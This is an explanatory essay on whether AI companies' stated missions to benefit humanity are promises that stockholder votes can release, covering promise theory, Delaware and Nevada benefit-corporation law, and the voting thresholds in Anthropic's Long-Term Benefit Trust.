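# Who can change the mission commitments of AI companies, and whether changing them releases the companies from a promise

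## Promises, release and the power to amend

The American AI companies OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes Claude, have each written an aim of benefiting humanity into their certificate of incorporation, the founding document that a US corporation files with its state. The broadcaster CNA quoted both certificates in September 2026, while Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public. Anthropic's certificate, dated 7 May 2026, gives its purpose as "to responsibly develop and maintain advanced AI for the long term benefit of humanity". The certificate of OpenAI Group PBC, dated 28 October 2025, gives its mission as to "ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity", including by conducting or funding AI research. (Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, loosely means AI that could do most of the mental work people do.) Both name humanity as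 the beneficiary, but Anthropic describes a way of working, while OpenAI describes an outcome that no single company controls.

Anthropic and OpenAI are both public benefit corporations (PBCs), for-profit companies whose directors must balance the stockholders' interests with a stated public benefit and the interests of the people their conduct affects. The directors form the board, which oversees the company and chooses its chief executive. Stockholders normally elect the directors, but a corporation can divide its stock into classes with different rights to vote, elect directors or receive money. A trust is an arrangement in which trustees hold property for a set purpose or for someone else's benefit. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust holds one class of the company's shares and uses it to elect some of the directors. Bret Taylor (2025), writing as chair of OpenAI's board in *Built to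 benefit everyone*, said that the nonprofit OpenAI Foundation controls the for-profit company and that the two have the same mission.

When an AI company makes a commitment to humanity, the people who can change it are stockholders, directors and trustees. Anthropic disclosed one such power when it announced the Trust. It described "failsafe" provisions under which a large enough supermajority of stockholders (a required vote well above half) can change the Trust and its powers without the trustees' consent. If a group like that votes to change a commitment made to humanity, does the vote release the company from its promise, or has the company broken the promise while following the correct procedure?

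### Who can release a promisor

A promise creates a new duty to particular people. Everyone owes everyone else the duty not to injure, but the person who makes a promise (the promisor) owes the duty to keep it only to those who received it (the promisees), as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Promises* (2008) explains. A promisee can release the promisor from this duty, so that not keeping the promise no longer wrongs the promisee.

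Suppose a woman runs a well that she owns with four partners. She tells a nearby village that it will have water every summer, and the villagers accept and give up digging their own well. Years earlier, she had signed a partnership agreement that lets the partners cancel any supply if three of them vote to do so.

The legal philosopher Joseph Raz's account of promising offers a reason why release should belong to the villagers. He treated promising as a "normative power", an ability to impose or repeal duties by an act meant to do so. People have this power because it is valuable for them to have it. In a passage reproduced in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Raz found that value in commitment to others, which makes dependence, trust and joint action possible. If the well-owner could cancel her promise whenever she liked, the village would have little to depend on. Raz also held that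 a promise gives the promisor a reason to disregard most of the considerations against keeping it, so the well-owner is not supposed to reconsider the village's claim each time a bottling firm makes her an offer. He cautioned that the value of such powers needs a somewhat different explanation when institutions hold them, which matters for companies.

In *A simple theory of promising*, David Owens (2006) argued that promising exists because people want authority over what others do, not just information about it. In his example, a driver who merely announces that he intends to give someone a lift home may change his mind, so long as he was sincere and gives fair warning. A driver who promises the lift gives the passenger authority over the decision, and she may insist on it even if the walk would do her good. She may also release him, because she would not control the matter if she had to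 insist. Owens argued that the driver cannot reserve a right to change his mind and offer a warning or compensation instead, because he would then not have granted the authority that makes it a promise.

T. M. Scanlon bases the duty to keep a promise on expectations, an approach that Owens attacks, but he too lets the promisee decide whether to release the promisor. His "Principle F" applies, roughly, when A deliberately leads B to expect that A will do X, knows that B wants to be assured of this, acts in order to assure B, and has good reason to think that he has succeeded. If both of them know all this, A must do X unless B agrees that it need not be done or there is a "special justification" for not doing it. The principle doesn't require anyone else's consent. Scanlon (1998), in *Promising*, noted that many philosophers explain why promises bind by appealing to the rules of a social practice,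 while others see a direct wrong to the person whose expectations the promisor disappoints. The promisee has the power of release on both Owens's and Scanlon's accounts, which is a good reason to take that power as given.

In *Promises, Commitments, and the Nature of Obligation*, Crescente Molina (2023) argued that only the promisee can release someone from a promise, but that some other undertakings can be ended by the person bound as well. If keeping a promise becomes unfairly hard on the promisor, the promisee has a reason to release him, but the hardship does not itself release him. A member of a political party, by contrast, can end her duty of loyalty by resigning. While she belongs, her comrades may blame her if she plots with the party's rivals. If she resigns in the middle of a fight, they may resent it and demand an explanation, but she has not breached a duty of loyalty, because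 she no longer has one.

A defender of amendment clauses could say that company missions are like this, binding while they stand and open to change by the company that adopted them. This is a good argument, but it depends on two conditions. First, the party who is bound must hold the second key. In the well case the partners hold it, though a corporation can act only through people such as its directors and stockholders, so their vote may count as its own act. Second, the other party must have agreed to the weaker arrangement. Molina's two-key undertakings depend on acceptance just as promises do, and villagers who thought they had accepted a promise did not accept a weaker arrangement.

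### Release, justification, breach and amendment

Suppose that July comes and the village gets no water.

If the villagers met, saw that a new pipeline served them better, and told the well-owner she no longer had to keep her promise, then they released her from it, and she wronged nobody by not keeping it.

Perhaps a fire broke out on the next farm and she sent all the water there. Most people would say she did right. But the villagers did not release her from her promise, and it seems natural to think that she owes them an explanation, and water again once the fire is out. This is justified non-performance, which Scanlon's principle distinguishes from release by putting "special justification" and B's consent in separate clauses. A company that departed from its mission in an emergency might likewise be justified without anyone having released it.

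If she sold the July water to the bottling firm because it paid more, that was a breach, because she had neither consent nor a good enough reason.

Or perhaps three partners voted to cancel the supply, as the partnership agreement allows. They used an amendment power, which is a legal power to change the text of a charter, trust agreement, contract or policy. Their vote settles what the partnership must legally do, and may leave the well-owner unable to deliver. It doesn't settle whether the village has a complaint, because the villagers took no part in it. The vote count would be the same whether the partners acted because the villagers asked them to, because of the fire, or because of the bottling firm.

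Much depends on what she told the village at the start. If she said it would have water every summer unless her partners voted against it, she made a more limited promise, and cancelling the supply after such a vote doesn't break it. If she knew about the agreement but left out that condition, she promised something she had no power to give alone. It is harder to judge the case between these, in which she didn't mention the partners but any villager could have found the agreement in a public office. A certificate of incorporation on file with a state is similar to that agreement.

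### Is a mission statement a promise?

All of this assumes that the companies promised something. There are real grounds for doubting it.

One difficulty is that promises are made to a person or people, as the philosopher Stephen Darwall says in a passage in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, and humanity is an unusual promisee. It includes people who have not been born, and it has no assembly that could answer on its behalf. This difficulty may be less serious than it looks. Hallie Liberto argues that a promise can create a duty before anyone accepts it, drawing on cases in which the promisee is absent or has not yet been determined. If the owner of a well promises water to whoever moves into the village's empty houses, she seems bound to somebody, though she cannot yet say to whom.

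It is harder to show that a company intended to be bound. For Owens, a promise requires intending to take on an obligation and communicating that intention. He borrows an example from the lawyer Charles Fried, in which a man sells a house, keeps the vacant lot beside it, and tells the buyer that he intends to build his own home there. Several years later he sells the lot to someone who builds a gas station. If he was sincere and reasonable and made no promise, he need not have wronged the buyer, even if the buyer is annoyed. A mission statement could likewise be a sincere account of a plan. Another explanation for it is that the law requires every PBC to state a public benefit in its certificate. Anthropic has also observed that the general public does not contract directly with a corporation, but this shows only that there is no contract, and most promises between people are not contracts.

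Scanlon thinks that someone who knowingly gives an assurance but does not mean to be bound should say so at the time, in words such as "This is my present intention, but of course I may change my mind." Owens finds it rather unfair to bind someone to do what he said he would merely because he forgot to add a disclaimer. That worry has less force for a company with lawyers. Neither mission statement quoted above includes such a warning. Anthropic's disclosure of the failsafe provisions is a kind of warning, but it concerns the Trust and its powers, and a reader could understand it without inferring that the purpose itself could be revised.

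A promise may also need to be accepted. Darwall compares it to a gift, which takes effect only if the recipient accepts it or at least does not refuse it. Owens counts silence as acceptance, because people usually welcome what others promise them. That assumption works better in a village than for advanced AI, which some people would prefer that nobody built. The silence of people who have never heard of a company's mission is also poor evidence that they accept it. Principle F has a similar problem because it applies only where the promisee knows about the assurance, so it fits employees, donors and an attentive public much better than it fits humanity. One solution, which the encyclopedia credits to a philosopher named Albrecht, is for the promisor to accept on the promisee's behalf, as parents do when they promise a small child a good education. But this is open only to a promisor who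 is already responsible for the promisee, and a company could not easily claim to be humanity's guardian.

It might be better to think of a mission as an oath. Kyle Fruh argues that oaths bind without being owed to anyone, and Alida Liberman argues that oaths and vows are resolutions that allow no exceptions. On this view, a mission could bind a company without a promisee. That would not obviously make it easier for the company to get free, because without a promisee nobody can grant a release, and the lack of a promisee does not give stockholders the power to grant one by vote. A sceptic could reply with Thomas Hobbes's argument that whoever can bind can also release, so a person bound only to himself is not bound at all.

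The doubts about acceptance seem the strongest of these. They may well limit the promisees to people who heard the assurance and relied on it, but they do less to show that nobody received a promise. Both companies use their missions to ask for trust, and Taylor called the people OpenAI's mission is addressed to "the public we serve". The question of release arises only if the missions are promises, which is plausible enough to assume in order to ask who could then release the companies.

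### How a commitment can lapse

A commitment can stop binding in practice without any promisee agreeing to the change. Here, "de facto release" means a change by someone other than the promisee after which the commitment no longer has practical force, whether or not it still binds morally.

The simplest way is to change the words. The partners replace "every summer" with "when supplies allow", and the well-owner can then withhold water without violating the text.

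The people who apply a commitment can also change while its wording stays the same. For example, the partners might appoint a new manager who thinks the agreement requires only one tanker in August. In a company, whoever can appoint and remove directors can make this kind of change without amending the certificate. An override, which is a legal power to set aside a decision of the body that guards a mission or to end that body's role, can similarly leave the mission's wording unchanged.

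A commitment can also be broken without being amended, if nobody who can enforce it does so. Suppose the partners who own a well stop supplying the water they agreed to give villagers. If only a partner may bring a claim, and the partners are content, the villagers would have to buy a share in the well before they could complain. Public benefit corporations (PBCs) are close to this position. CNA reported that a stockholder who wants to sue the board for neglecting the public benefit must own at least 2% of the stock or hold stock worth $2 million, and that no law requires an independent audit of whether the company keeps to its mission. Investors can pool their holdings to reach the threshold, but members of the public who own no stock have no holdings to pool.

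## How company law lets a public purpose be changed

Anthropic and OpenAI Group PBC are both Delaware corporations, and Delaware law lets a corporation change its purpose. The Delaware Code's *Amendment of Certificate of Incorporation; Changes in Capital and Capital Stock* allows a corporation to amend its certificate to "change, substitute, enlarge or diminish" its business, powers or purposes. A purpose that names the public as its beneficiary had extra protection under these rules until 2020, but no longer does.

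### The ordinary route in Delaware

To change the company's purpose, the directors must first pass a resolution that sets out the new wording and declares it advisable. They then put the amendment to the stockholders at a meeting, where it passes if the holders of a majority of the outstanding voting stock support it. "Outstanding" stock means every share that investors hold, so not voting has the same effect as voting no. The company then files a certificate of amendment with the state, and the new purpose replaces the old one.

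A law textbook on Open Casebook describes the certificate of incorporation as "not a 'forever' contract", but points out that only directors can propose an amendment and that they need stockholders' approval to adopt it. A board that wants to keep a public purpose can therefore refuse to propose a change, however many stockholders want one. But stockholders who can elect a new board can choose directors who will propose it.

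Stockholders may not need a meeting to change the purpose. Under a rule that the Delaware General Assembly's *Chapter 256* restated in 2020, stockholders with enough votes to pass a measure can sign written consents instead, without notifying the others first, unless the company's certificate of incorporation provides otherwise. The company must promptly tell the stockholders who didn't sign. It has no similar duty to tell the public, but anyone can find the amendment in the state's records once the company has filed it.

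Some amendments also need a separate vote by one class of stock. Under the general rule, a class votes separately if an amendment would change the number or face value of its shares, or would harm its "powers, preferences, or special rights". A public purpose belongs to the whole corporation, so rewording it would not normally require a separate class vote under this rule.

A company can require a larger vote in its own certificate than Delaware law does by default, and stockholders can remove that requirement only by the same larger vote. If a certificate requires an 80% vote to change the purpose, for example, a bare majority cannot delete the requirement and then change the purpose by an ordinary vote. Anthropic and OpenAI Group both have special voting or consent rules on top of the state's defaults, so the defaults are only the starting point for analyzing either company.

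### How Delaware lowered the threshold

Delaware at first made public purposes harder to change than other parts of a certificate. When it created PBCs in 2013, the Delaware General Assembly's *An Act to Amend Title 8 of the Delaware Code* required two thirds of the outstanding shares of each class, including classes that normally had no vote, to approve deleting or amending a public benefit. The legislature later changed the rule twice.

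| In force from | Vote needed to become a PBC | Vote needed for a PBC to drop or rewrite its public benefit |
|---|---|---|
| August 2013 | 90% of each class, voting or not | Two thirds of each class, voting or not |
| August 2015 | Two thirds of the voting stock | Two thirds of the voting stock |
| July 2020 | Majority of the voting stock | Majority of the voting stock |

The 2015 change kept the fraction needed to drop the public benefit at two thirds, but it ended each class of stock's power to block the decision. In a PBC with 60 ordinary shares, 30 founders' shares and 10 employees' shares, suppose the employees' shares normally carry no vote and each of the others carries one. Under the 2013 law, dropping the public benefit took 40 ordinary shares, 20 founders' shares and 7 employees' shares, so the founders could block it with 11 shares and the employees with 4. Under the version in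 the Delaware Code's *Certain amendments and mergers; votes required; appraisal rights* (2019), it took 60 of the 90 votes, so the ordinary stockholders could do it alone if they all agreed. Today it takes a majority of 46 votes.

The 2013 rules were also much stricter about becoming a PBC than about ceasing to be one. A stockholder who objected when an ordinary corporation became a PBC could seek appraisal, in which a court sets the fair value of the shares and the stockholder is bought out. The Act created no such right for a stockholder who had invested because of the public benefit and then saw the company drop it. The supermajority requirements seem mainly to have protected investors from having a public purpose forced on them. They also gave the public some protection, but only through stockholders who cared about the purpose.

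*Delaware Makes it Easier for Corporations to Become Public Benefit Corporations* (2020), by the law firm Potter Anderson, explained the 2020 change as a way to lower the hurdles for corporations that wanted the status. The same amendments made the status easier to give up, so that a bare majority of investors can now end what once took two thirds of every class of stock to end. There is a reasonable argument for lowering both hurdles together, since a board may be more willing to try a form it can later abandon, and a state that made exit hard might end up with fewer PBCs. But easier exit hurts anyone outside the company who relied on the purpose.

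### Mergers, sales and moves abroad

A PBC can also drop its public purpose without amending it, by merging into an ordinary corporation. Its stockholders may then receive shares in a company whose certificate has no public benefit. The 2013 and 2015 rules required the special vote for such a merger too, unless the other company's certificate contained identical public benefit provisions. The 2020 amendments removed that requirement. The only remaining merger rule in the Delaware Code's PBC chapter, *Public Benefit Corporations*, prevents a nonprofit corporation without stock from merging with a PBC.

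A company can also drop its public purpose when it sells its business. In 2026 the shoe company Allbirds agreed to sell its footwear business and brand after a run of losses, and announced that it would move into AI computing (Roytburg, *Allbirds ditches sneaker business to pivot to AI compute*, 2026). Allbirds' *Proxy Statement for the Special Meeting of Stockholders* (2026) still described the company as "a Delaware public benefit corporation". At the meeting on 3 June, stockholders approved the sale and an amendment to the certificate of incorporation. According to Quartr's *Allbirds (BIRD) AGM 2026 summary* (2026), the amendment would remove the company's public benefit corporation status because of the sale. Allbirds' *Form 8-K* (2026) recorded 26,898,660 votes for the amendment and 28,038 against. The company has since renamed itself Smartbird, and its *Notice of Annual Meeting of Stockholders*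 (2026) describes it only as "a Delaware corporation".

The stockholders clearly wanted this, and a company that is losing money on shoes has good reason to stop making them. But the order of events matters for other PBCs. A public benefit provision binds only the corporation whose certificate contains it, so a buyer takes the corporation's property free of that provision unless the contract of sale adds some condition. If an AI company sold its models this way, its certificate could still commit it to benefiting humanity while the models belonged to a buyer who had made no such promise.

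A corporation can also move its legal home to another country, where different rules on corporate purposes may apply. Delaware used to require the consent of every stockholder for this, including those without a vote. The National Law Review (2023) reported that the state had reduced the requirement to a majority of the outstanding voting stock.

Whoever buys a PBC can often decide what happens to its purpose, so it matters whether the directors may refuse a buyer. When the directors of an ordinary Delaware corporation sell control of it, the Revlon standard requires them to follow a process reasonably designed to get the best price reasonably available. On 29 July 2026, Vice Chancellor Nathan Cook of the Delaware Court of Chancery, the state's specialist business court, held that the duty to maximise the price does not apply to PBC directors. According to the law firm Cooley (2026), he reasoned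 that the statute requires PBC directors to balance the stockholders' financial interests against two other sets of interests, so a court can't judge them on price alone.

The case, *Drakes Landing Associates v. Tilden Park Capital Management*, concerned MPower Financing, a PBC that finances international students and ran short of cash in early 2025. The plaintiffs challenged a financing deal that MPower's board had approved, and accused the lenders of helping the directors breach their duties. The court dismissed all the claims. According to Reed Smith (2026), another law firm, the court suggested that a modified form of close review might apply to PBC directors in such cases, but did not decide what that review would involve.

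Under this ruling, the directors of a company with a mission can refuse a rich buyer who would scrap the purpose, and stockholders will find it harder to sue them for the lost money. But the directors have no duty to refuse, and they may also accept a lower price from a buyer who cares nothing for the purpose, as long as they can defend the balance they struck.

### Who can enforce the purpose while it lasts

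The plaintiffs in the MPower case lost because of a protection that covers most decisions by PBC directors. A director satisfies the duty to balance if the decision is informed and disinterested and is "not such that no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve". A board that read the papers and had no conflicting interest would almost certainly satisfy the duty even if it gave slightly too little weight to humanity. Owning the company's stock does not by itself give a director a conflict of interest for this purpose.

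The statute's public benefit provisions also give directors no duty to the people a purpose is meant to help, or to anyone else, on account of their interest in the benefit. In the well example, the partnership agreement would name the village as the reason for the well but give villagers no right to complain about the water.

Stockholders can use the $2 million threshold to sue only if the company's shares trade on a national exchange. In a private company they need 2% of the shares, which would cost $2 billion if the company were worth $100 billion. If that company listed its shares, investors who together held $2 million of them could sue. An advocacy group could conceivably raise that much, so a public offering may do more to open a PBC to challenge than anything in its mission statement.

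The 2020 amendments also tightened this rule. The original text allowed stockholders above the threshold to bring a derivative suit, which is a claim on the corporation's behalf. The current text bars anyone below the threshold from bringing any type of action to enforce the balancing duty. Few people have tested any of this in court. *Delaware Court of Chancery Issues First Decision Addressing Public Benefit Corporations* (Greecher, Griffin-Stanco and colleagues, 2026) described the MPower ruling as the first on the duties of PBC directors, thirteen years after Delaware created the form. CNA noted that the online marketplace Etsy cited legal uncertainty as one reason for not becoming a PBC in 2017.

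Anyone who wanted to sue would first need to know how well the company was pursuing its public benefit. A PBC must give its stockholders a statement at least every two years. The statement covers the board's objectives for the public benefit, the standards the board chose to measure progress, facts about the results, and the board's own assessment of the company's success. The company doesn't have to publish the statement unless its certificate or bylaws require that. Goodwin's *New Amendment to Delaware General Corporation Law Solidifies Delaware's Status* (2020) contrasted these rules with those of the many states that require public annual reports and evaluation by a third party.

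### xAI gives up its status in Nevada

Nevada's rules are stricter than Delaware's on almost all of these points, but Elon Musk's AI company xAI still dropped its public purpose within about a year. Musk started xAI in 2023 and incorporated it in Nevada as a benefit corporation, the state's equivalent of a PBC. According to The Decoder, its stated purpose was to have a "material positive impact on society and the environment" overall. That wording comes almost entirely from Nevada's definition of the "general public benefit" that every benefit corporation in the state must pursue. It is therefore weaker evidence of a promise than a mission that a company wrote itself, although xAI chose the status voluntarily.

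*Benefit Corporations*, in the Nevada Revised Statutes, lets a company end its benefit corporation status only with the approval of two thirds of the votes in every class or series of shares, including shares that otherwise carry no vote. The same threshold applies to a merger that would end the status and to a sale of substantially all the company's property outside its usual business. Delaware's original 2013 rule was similar but did not cover asset sales.

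xAI ended its status on 9 May 2024. Most people learned of it in August 2025, when the broadcaster CNBC reported on records held by Nevada's secretary of state. A group called Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology had found the filings, according to a video summary on Dailymotion. In the meantime, Fortune (2025) had listed xAI among the AI companies that were public benefit corporations, a year after it stopped being one. In the same month, Musk's lawyer described xAI as one in court filings against OpenAI, apparently without knowing about the change.

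Nothing in these reports suggests that xAI broke Nevada's rules. The vote count does not appear to be public, but a two-thirds vote of every class is not hard to get in a young private company whose founder and investors agree. A supermajority requirement lets a minority of owners block a change, so it can't protect outsiders when all the owners want the change.

The fifteen months of silence also cast doubt on whether a public filing counts as a warning. Anyone could have found xAI's amendment in Nevada's records, just as a villager could have found the well-owner's partnership agreement in a public office, but a national magazine and the founder's own lawyer both missed the amendment. It is therefore hard to treat humanity's silence during those months as consent.

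Nevada requires a benefit corporation to report every year using an independent body's standard, but according to the Dailymotion summary, xAI had never published an impact report. It may have had to publish only one, because it held the status so briefly. In 2025 xAI merged with X, Musk's social media company, and did not become a benefit corporation again. SpaceX, Musk's rocket company, bought it in February 2026. If xAI had still been a benefit corporation, any merger that ended its status would have needed a two-thirds vote of every class of shareholders.

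### Two forms that are harder to change

The United Kingdom took a different approach in 2004, when it created the community interest company for businesses that serve a community rather than mainly their owners. The company's members can vote to change its stated objects, but the change takes effect only if a public official, the Regulator of Community Interest Companies, approves it. The Regulator asks whether a reasonable person might think the company's activities would still benefit the community.

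An "asset lock" restricts what a community interest company can do with its property. The company can't give its assets to its members or sell them cheaply, except to another body with a similar lock or for the community's benefit, and the law caps the dividends it can pay to ordinary investors. If it closes, it must pay its debts and return its members' capital, and anything left goes to another locked body. It can't simply vote to become an ordinary company, although it can become a charity. It could still sell a failing shoe business at full price, but the proceeds would stay under the lock.

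The rules for a British community interest company protect its money better than its particular mission. A company set up to run a village shop could probably persuade the Regulator to let it run a bus service instead, because both benefit a community. The dividend cap is also a serious argument for a more flexible form, because an AI company that needs tens of billions of dollars for computing could hardly raise that much from investors whose returns the law limits.

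Denmark's enterprise foundations have purposes that are hard to change, yet some control very large businesses, such as the drug company Novo Nordisk and the brewer Carlsberg. An enterprise foundation is a self-governing body that runs a business or controls one through its shares. Its founder gives up the assets for good and sets out the foundation's purpose in its charter. The foundation has no stockholders who could vote to change that purpose. Its board can propose a change, but a public authority has to agree.

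The companies below the foundation can still raise money from ordinary investors and change their businesses without changing the foundation's purpose. Danish patients and beer drinkers get no vote on that purpose, and the authority's approval would not amount to their consent. But to change it, the board has to persuade an official who doesn't stand to profit from the change. Delaware's default rules don't require a PBC's directors and stockholders to do that.

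## Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust and the stockholder supermajority

Under Delaware's default rules, nobody represents the public when a company changes its purpose. In 2023 Anthropic gave the outside trustees of its Long-Term Benefit Trust the right to elect a growing share of its directors, and eventually most of them. Those directors could block a new purpose, but failsafe provisions let a supermajority of stockholders bypass the trustees. As of early October 2026, Anthropic had not published the agreement that governs the Trust.

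### How the Trust works

Private companies usually raise money in lettered rounds, and investors in each round often get preferred stock, which has rights that common stock lacks. Anthropic wrote an early version of the Trust, called the Long-Term Benefit Committee, into the documents for its Series A round in 2021. The committee was not due to elect a director until 2023, and in the meantime Anthropic redesigned it with outside lawyers. When the company closed its Series C round, it created Class T, a new class of stock for the Trust alone. It also added a board seat for investors in Series C and later rounds to fill.

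Class T stock is worth almost nothing as an investment. *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry’s Risk*, by the Harvard legal scholars Fried and Reiter (2026), says that it pays no dividends and that its holder would get no money if the company closed. But it gives the Trust the right to elect and remove directors. At first the Trust could elect one of the five directors, then two, then three. Each increase came on a fixed date or once Anthropic had raised a set amount of money, whichever was earlier. The last date was in May 2027, but Anthropic raised money so quickly that the Trust was due to gain its majority in November 2024. The board has since grown to seven seats, and the Trust fills four of them.

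The Trust has five seats for voting trustees, who have no financial stake in Anthropic. The company's board chose the first five after a year-long search. They included Neil Buddy Shah of the Clinton Health Access Initiative, who became chair; Jason Matheny, who ran the RAND Corporation; and Paul Christiano, who founded the Alignment Research Center. Trustees serve one-year terms, and the sitting trustees choose new ones after consulting Anthropic's directors and chief executive. By January 2026, Shah was the only one of the original five still serving. The other trustees were Richard Fontaine and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former justice of the California Supreme Court whose appointment Anthropic (2026) had just announced. The Trust later appointed Ben Bernanke, a former chair of the US Federal Reserve.

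Anthropic's Trust is a "purpose trust", which means it has no beneficiaries. Morley, Berger and Simmerman, three lawyers who helped design it, wrote in *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* that its purpose mirrors the company's. The trustees therefore have the same three interests to balance as the directors of a PBC. They don't have to put humanity first, and as Fried and Reiter pointed out, they could always favour investors.

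The trustees can ask the company for information and resources, but it may refuse in order to protect customers' secrets or avoid clearly unreasonable expense. They also get advance notice of some major events, including five days' notice of a transfer of shares carrying half or more of the voting power. According to loops (2026), in *Anthropic's corporate structure*, a post on the forum LessWrong, these events also include the transfer of a sufficiently capable AI model. That notice would alert the trustees to the kind of sale that could separate Anthropic's models from its mission, but they could stop the sale only through the directors they had elected.

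The trustees have sometimes been slow to use their main power. They were supposed to elect their first director in the autumn of 2023, but Anthropic didn't announce the election of Jay Kreps until May 2024. Kreps resigned in May 2026, and in October his seat was still empty. On loops's count, this left three directors whom the Trust had elected and three whom it had not, with the chief executive, Dario Amodei, able to break most ties. For as long as the seat is empty, the Trust's directors are not a majority. (Loops worked out by elimination that the Trust had elected Chris Liddell. Fried and Reiter, writing in the spring, listed him as a director whom the common stockholders had elected.)

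### Three ways to change the Trust

Morley and colleagues describe three ways to pass an amendment that would materially alter the Trust or its rights. The trustees and the stockholders can approve it together. The trustees and the directors could also approve it together, but only until the Trust gained the right to elect most of the board. A supermajority of stockholders can approve it without the trustees.

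The directors presumably lost their role because the trustees would otherwise have been making agreements with people they had chosen. Both remaining routes involve the stockholders, so the trustees can no longer make any important change to the arrangement without them, although the stockholders can make such changes without the trustees.

Anthropic defended the stockholders' override by saying that the Trust is an experiment and that few people get something like this right the first time. It expected the trustees to agree to most changes. But trustees who choose their own successors could turn out to be incompetent, or could use their power for purposes that have little to do with AI safety, and without an override nobody could remove them. The required supermajority was to rise as the Trust gained power, because by then Anthropic would have learned more and the stakes would be higher.

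These are good reasons for somebody to have an override, but weaker reasons for giving it to the stockholders, whose financial interests the trustees are supposed to weigh against everyone else's. Morley and colleagues openly wrote that the override "safeguards the interests of stockholders".

### The thresholds in the certificate

Anthropic's announcement of the Trust gave no figures for the supermajority. In 2024 Zach Stein-Perlman, who was tracking the safety practices of AI companies, obtained the company's certificate of incorporation from Delaware. He quoted the relevant clause in AI Lab Watch's *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation*. It defines a "Transfer Approval Threshold", which stockholders can meet by winning either three separate votes or one combined vote. The figures went up in November 2025, a year after the Trust's rights were due to reach their full extent.

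| Vote | Needed before November 2025 | Needed from November 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Separate vote: founders' voting common stock | More than half | At least 75% |
| Separate vote: Series A preferred stock | More than half | At least 50% |
| Separate vote: all other voting preferred stock | More than half | At least 75% |
| Or one combined vote of all stock with a general vote | At least 75% | At least 85% |

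Non-voting preferred stock doesn't count in any of these votes. The combined vote also excludes any votes attached to Class T stock, so the trustees can't vote to save their own powers. Common stock held by employees other than the founders counts only in the combined vote. The Series A requirement became very slightly easier to meet, because exactly half of that stock is now enough.

Besides meeting the threshold, any change to what the certificate said about the Trust needed approval from at least 75% of the board. On a board of five, that means four directors, including at least two of the three whom the Trust could elect. On a board of seven, it would mean six, including at least three of the Trust's four. Stein-Perlman thought this gave the Trust a great deal of protection against changes to the certificate. He also noticed a passage under which Anthropic apparently couldn't disempower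 the holder of the Class T stock at all while that stock existed, though he suspected he had misread it.

This doesn't fit well with Anthropic's account, in which an override needs only the stockholders. Stein-Perlman suggested that the account might instead describe the Trust agreement, which outsiders could not read.

The special threshold, as Stein-Perlman describes it, applies to the provisions about Class T stock and to the rules for amending the certificate, but it also seems to leave out the article that states the company's public benefit. If nothing else in Anthropic's documents protects that article, Delaware's ordinary majority rule applies to it. Fried and Reiter contradict themselves on whether the Trust can veto a change in the public benefit. They give it no such veto in their text but list one in a table.

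Even without a veto, the Trust can protect the purpose as long as it elects most of the directors, because those directors can refuse to propose a change. Stockholders would need the 85% override vote only to end the Trust. They could then elect a board willing to propose a new purpose and adopt that purpose by an ordinary majority.

Anthropic has already changed its stated purpose. Willison (2026) compared the certificates that Stein-Perlman had obtained and found that the first, from 2021, committed the company to AI for the "cultural, social and technological improvement of humanity". The later ones, up to 2024, have the present wording about humanity's long-term benefit. The new wording isn't obviously weaker, and the company was so young that hardly anyone could have relied on the old wording. But the change shows that the people who controlled Anthropic could reword its commitment to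 humanity without asking anyone outside.

### Who could block an override

If the Trust agreement uses the same 85% figure and there are 1,000 votes, not counting the excluded shares, stockholders need 850 votes to end the Trust. Stockholders with 151 votes can therefore block them.

Anthropic's seven co-founders are the most obvious people to block an override. Fried and Reiter cited an estimate from February 2026 that each founder's stake was worth about $7 billion when the company was worth $380 billion. By that estimate, the founders together own about 12.9% of the company, which isn't quite enough if every share has one vote. But if 15% of the shares were non-voting, the founders would have 12.9 of every 85 votes, or about 15.2%, which is just enough to block the override.

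This is one reason the type of stock Amazon and Google hold matters. TIME's *How Anthropic Designed Itself to Avoid OpenAI’s Mistakes* reported that by May 2024 Anthropic had raised $7 billion in a year, mostly from those two companies. Stein-Perlman at first worried that a few big investors like them could easily reach a supermajority. Any voting stock they own counts like anyone else's, but any non-voting preferred stock doesn't count, so it could neither help end the Trust nor help save it.

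The clause lists classes of stock, not the investors who own them, so it doesn't show how much of either company's stake can vote. Anthropic's plans for its public offering suggest that it prefers to keep such investors from voting. NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* reports that the plans include a separate Class N, mainly for strategic business partners, that has no general vote.

Stockholders who lost the combined vote could still turn to the three separate votes, where the founders have a stronger position. If the founders held equal amounts of voting common stock, any two of them could block this route by refusing, because the other five would hold only 71% of that stock, short of the 75% required. Holders of a little over a quarter of the other voting preferred stock could also block it, as could holders of more than half of the Series A stock. But none of these groups could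 save the Trust if 85% of all the votes were against it.

So the Trust is safe only if its supporters can defeat both the combined vote and at least one of the separate votes. In early 2026 the founders were close to being able to do this alone. They would lose some of that power each time Anthropic sold new voting shares to other people, unless Anthropic gave them extra votes, which it now plans to do through a company called Founder LLC. Either way, the founders have more influence than the trustees over whether the Trust survives.

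### What later documents leave open

Anthropic amended its certificate again in September 2026 to prepare for the public offering. Loops found no provision in the new version that lets other stockholders override the Trust. Class T stock can become ordinary common stock only with the Trust's consent and a supermajority of several classes of shares. Loops therefore inferred that the Trust agreement must contain the means of dismantling the Trust.

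That inference is probably right. Anthropic and its lawyers have both written that a large enough group of stockholders can act without the trustees, and if the certificate doesn't provide for this, another document must. It is less certain that the 85% figure applies in that document. Morley and colleagues wrote that the Trust agreement, the certificate and the other main contracts use a "single, harmonized set of processes" for important amendments, so the figures probably matched in 2023. But Fried and Reiter, who reviewed Anthropic's certificates from 2021 onwards, described the supermajority in the override as "unspecified".

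It is also unclear exactly what the stockholders could do with the override. Fried and Reiter wrote that the stockholders could amend the Trust and so "presumably" dismiss the trustees and the directors whom the trustees had chosen. The stockholders might rewrite the Trust agreement and install new trustees, who could then replace the Trust's directors. The new board could then approve any changes to the certificate. If the agreement allows this, the 75% board vote would delay a determined supermajority but wouldn't stop it.

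At least two other unpublished contracts may limit what the Trust can do. The certificate refers to a Voting Agreement, which loops thought might oblige the Trust to choose directors in certain ways. Another contract is the Investors' Rights Agreement. Under earlier certificates, some board decisions listed in that agreement needed the support of either 61% of directors or the director whom the preferred stockholders elect. Four of seven directors is 57%, so the Trust's directors could not have made those decisions alone. The September amendment removed this rule from the certificate, but loops expected that the investors' agreement still gives that director some powers.

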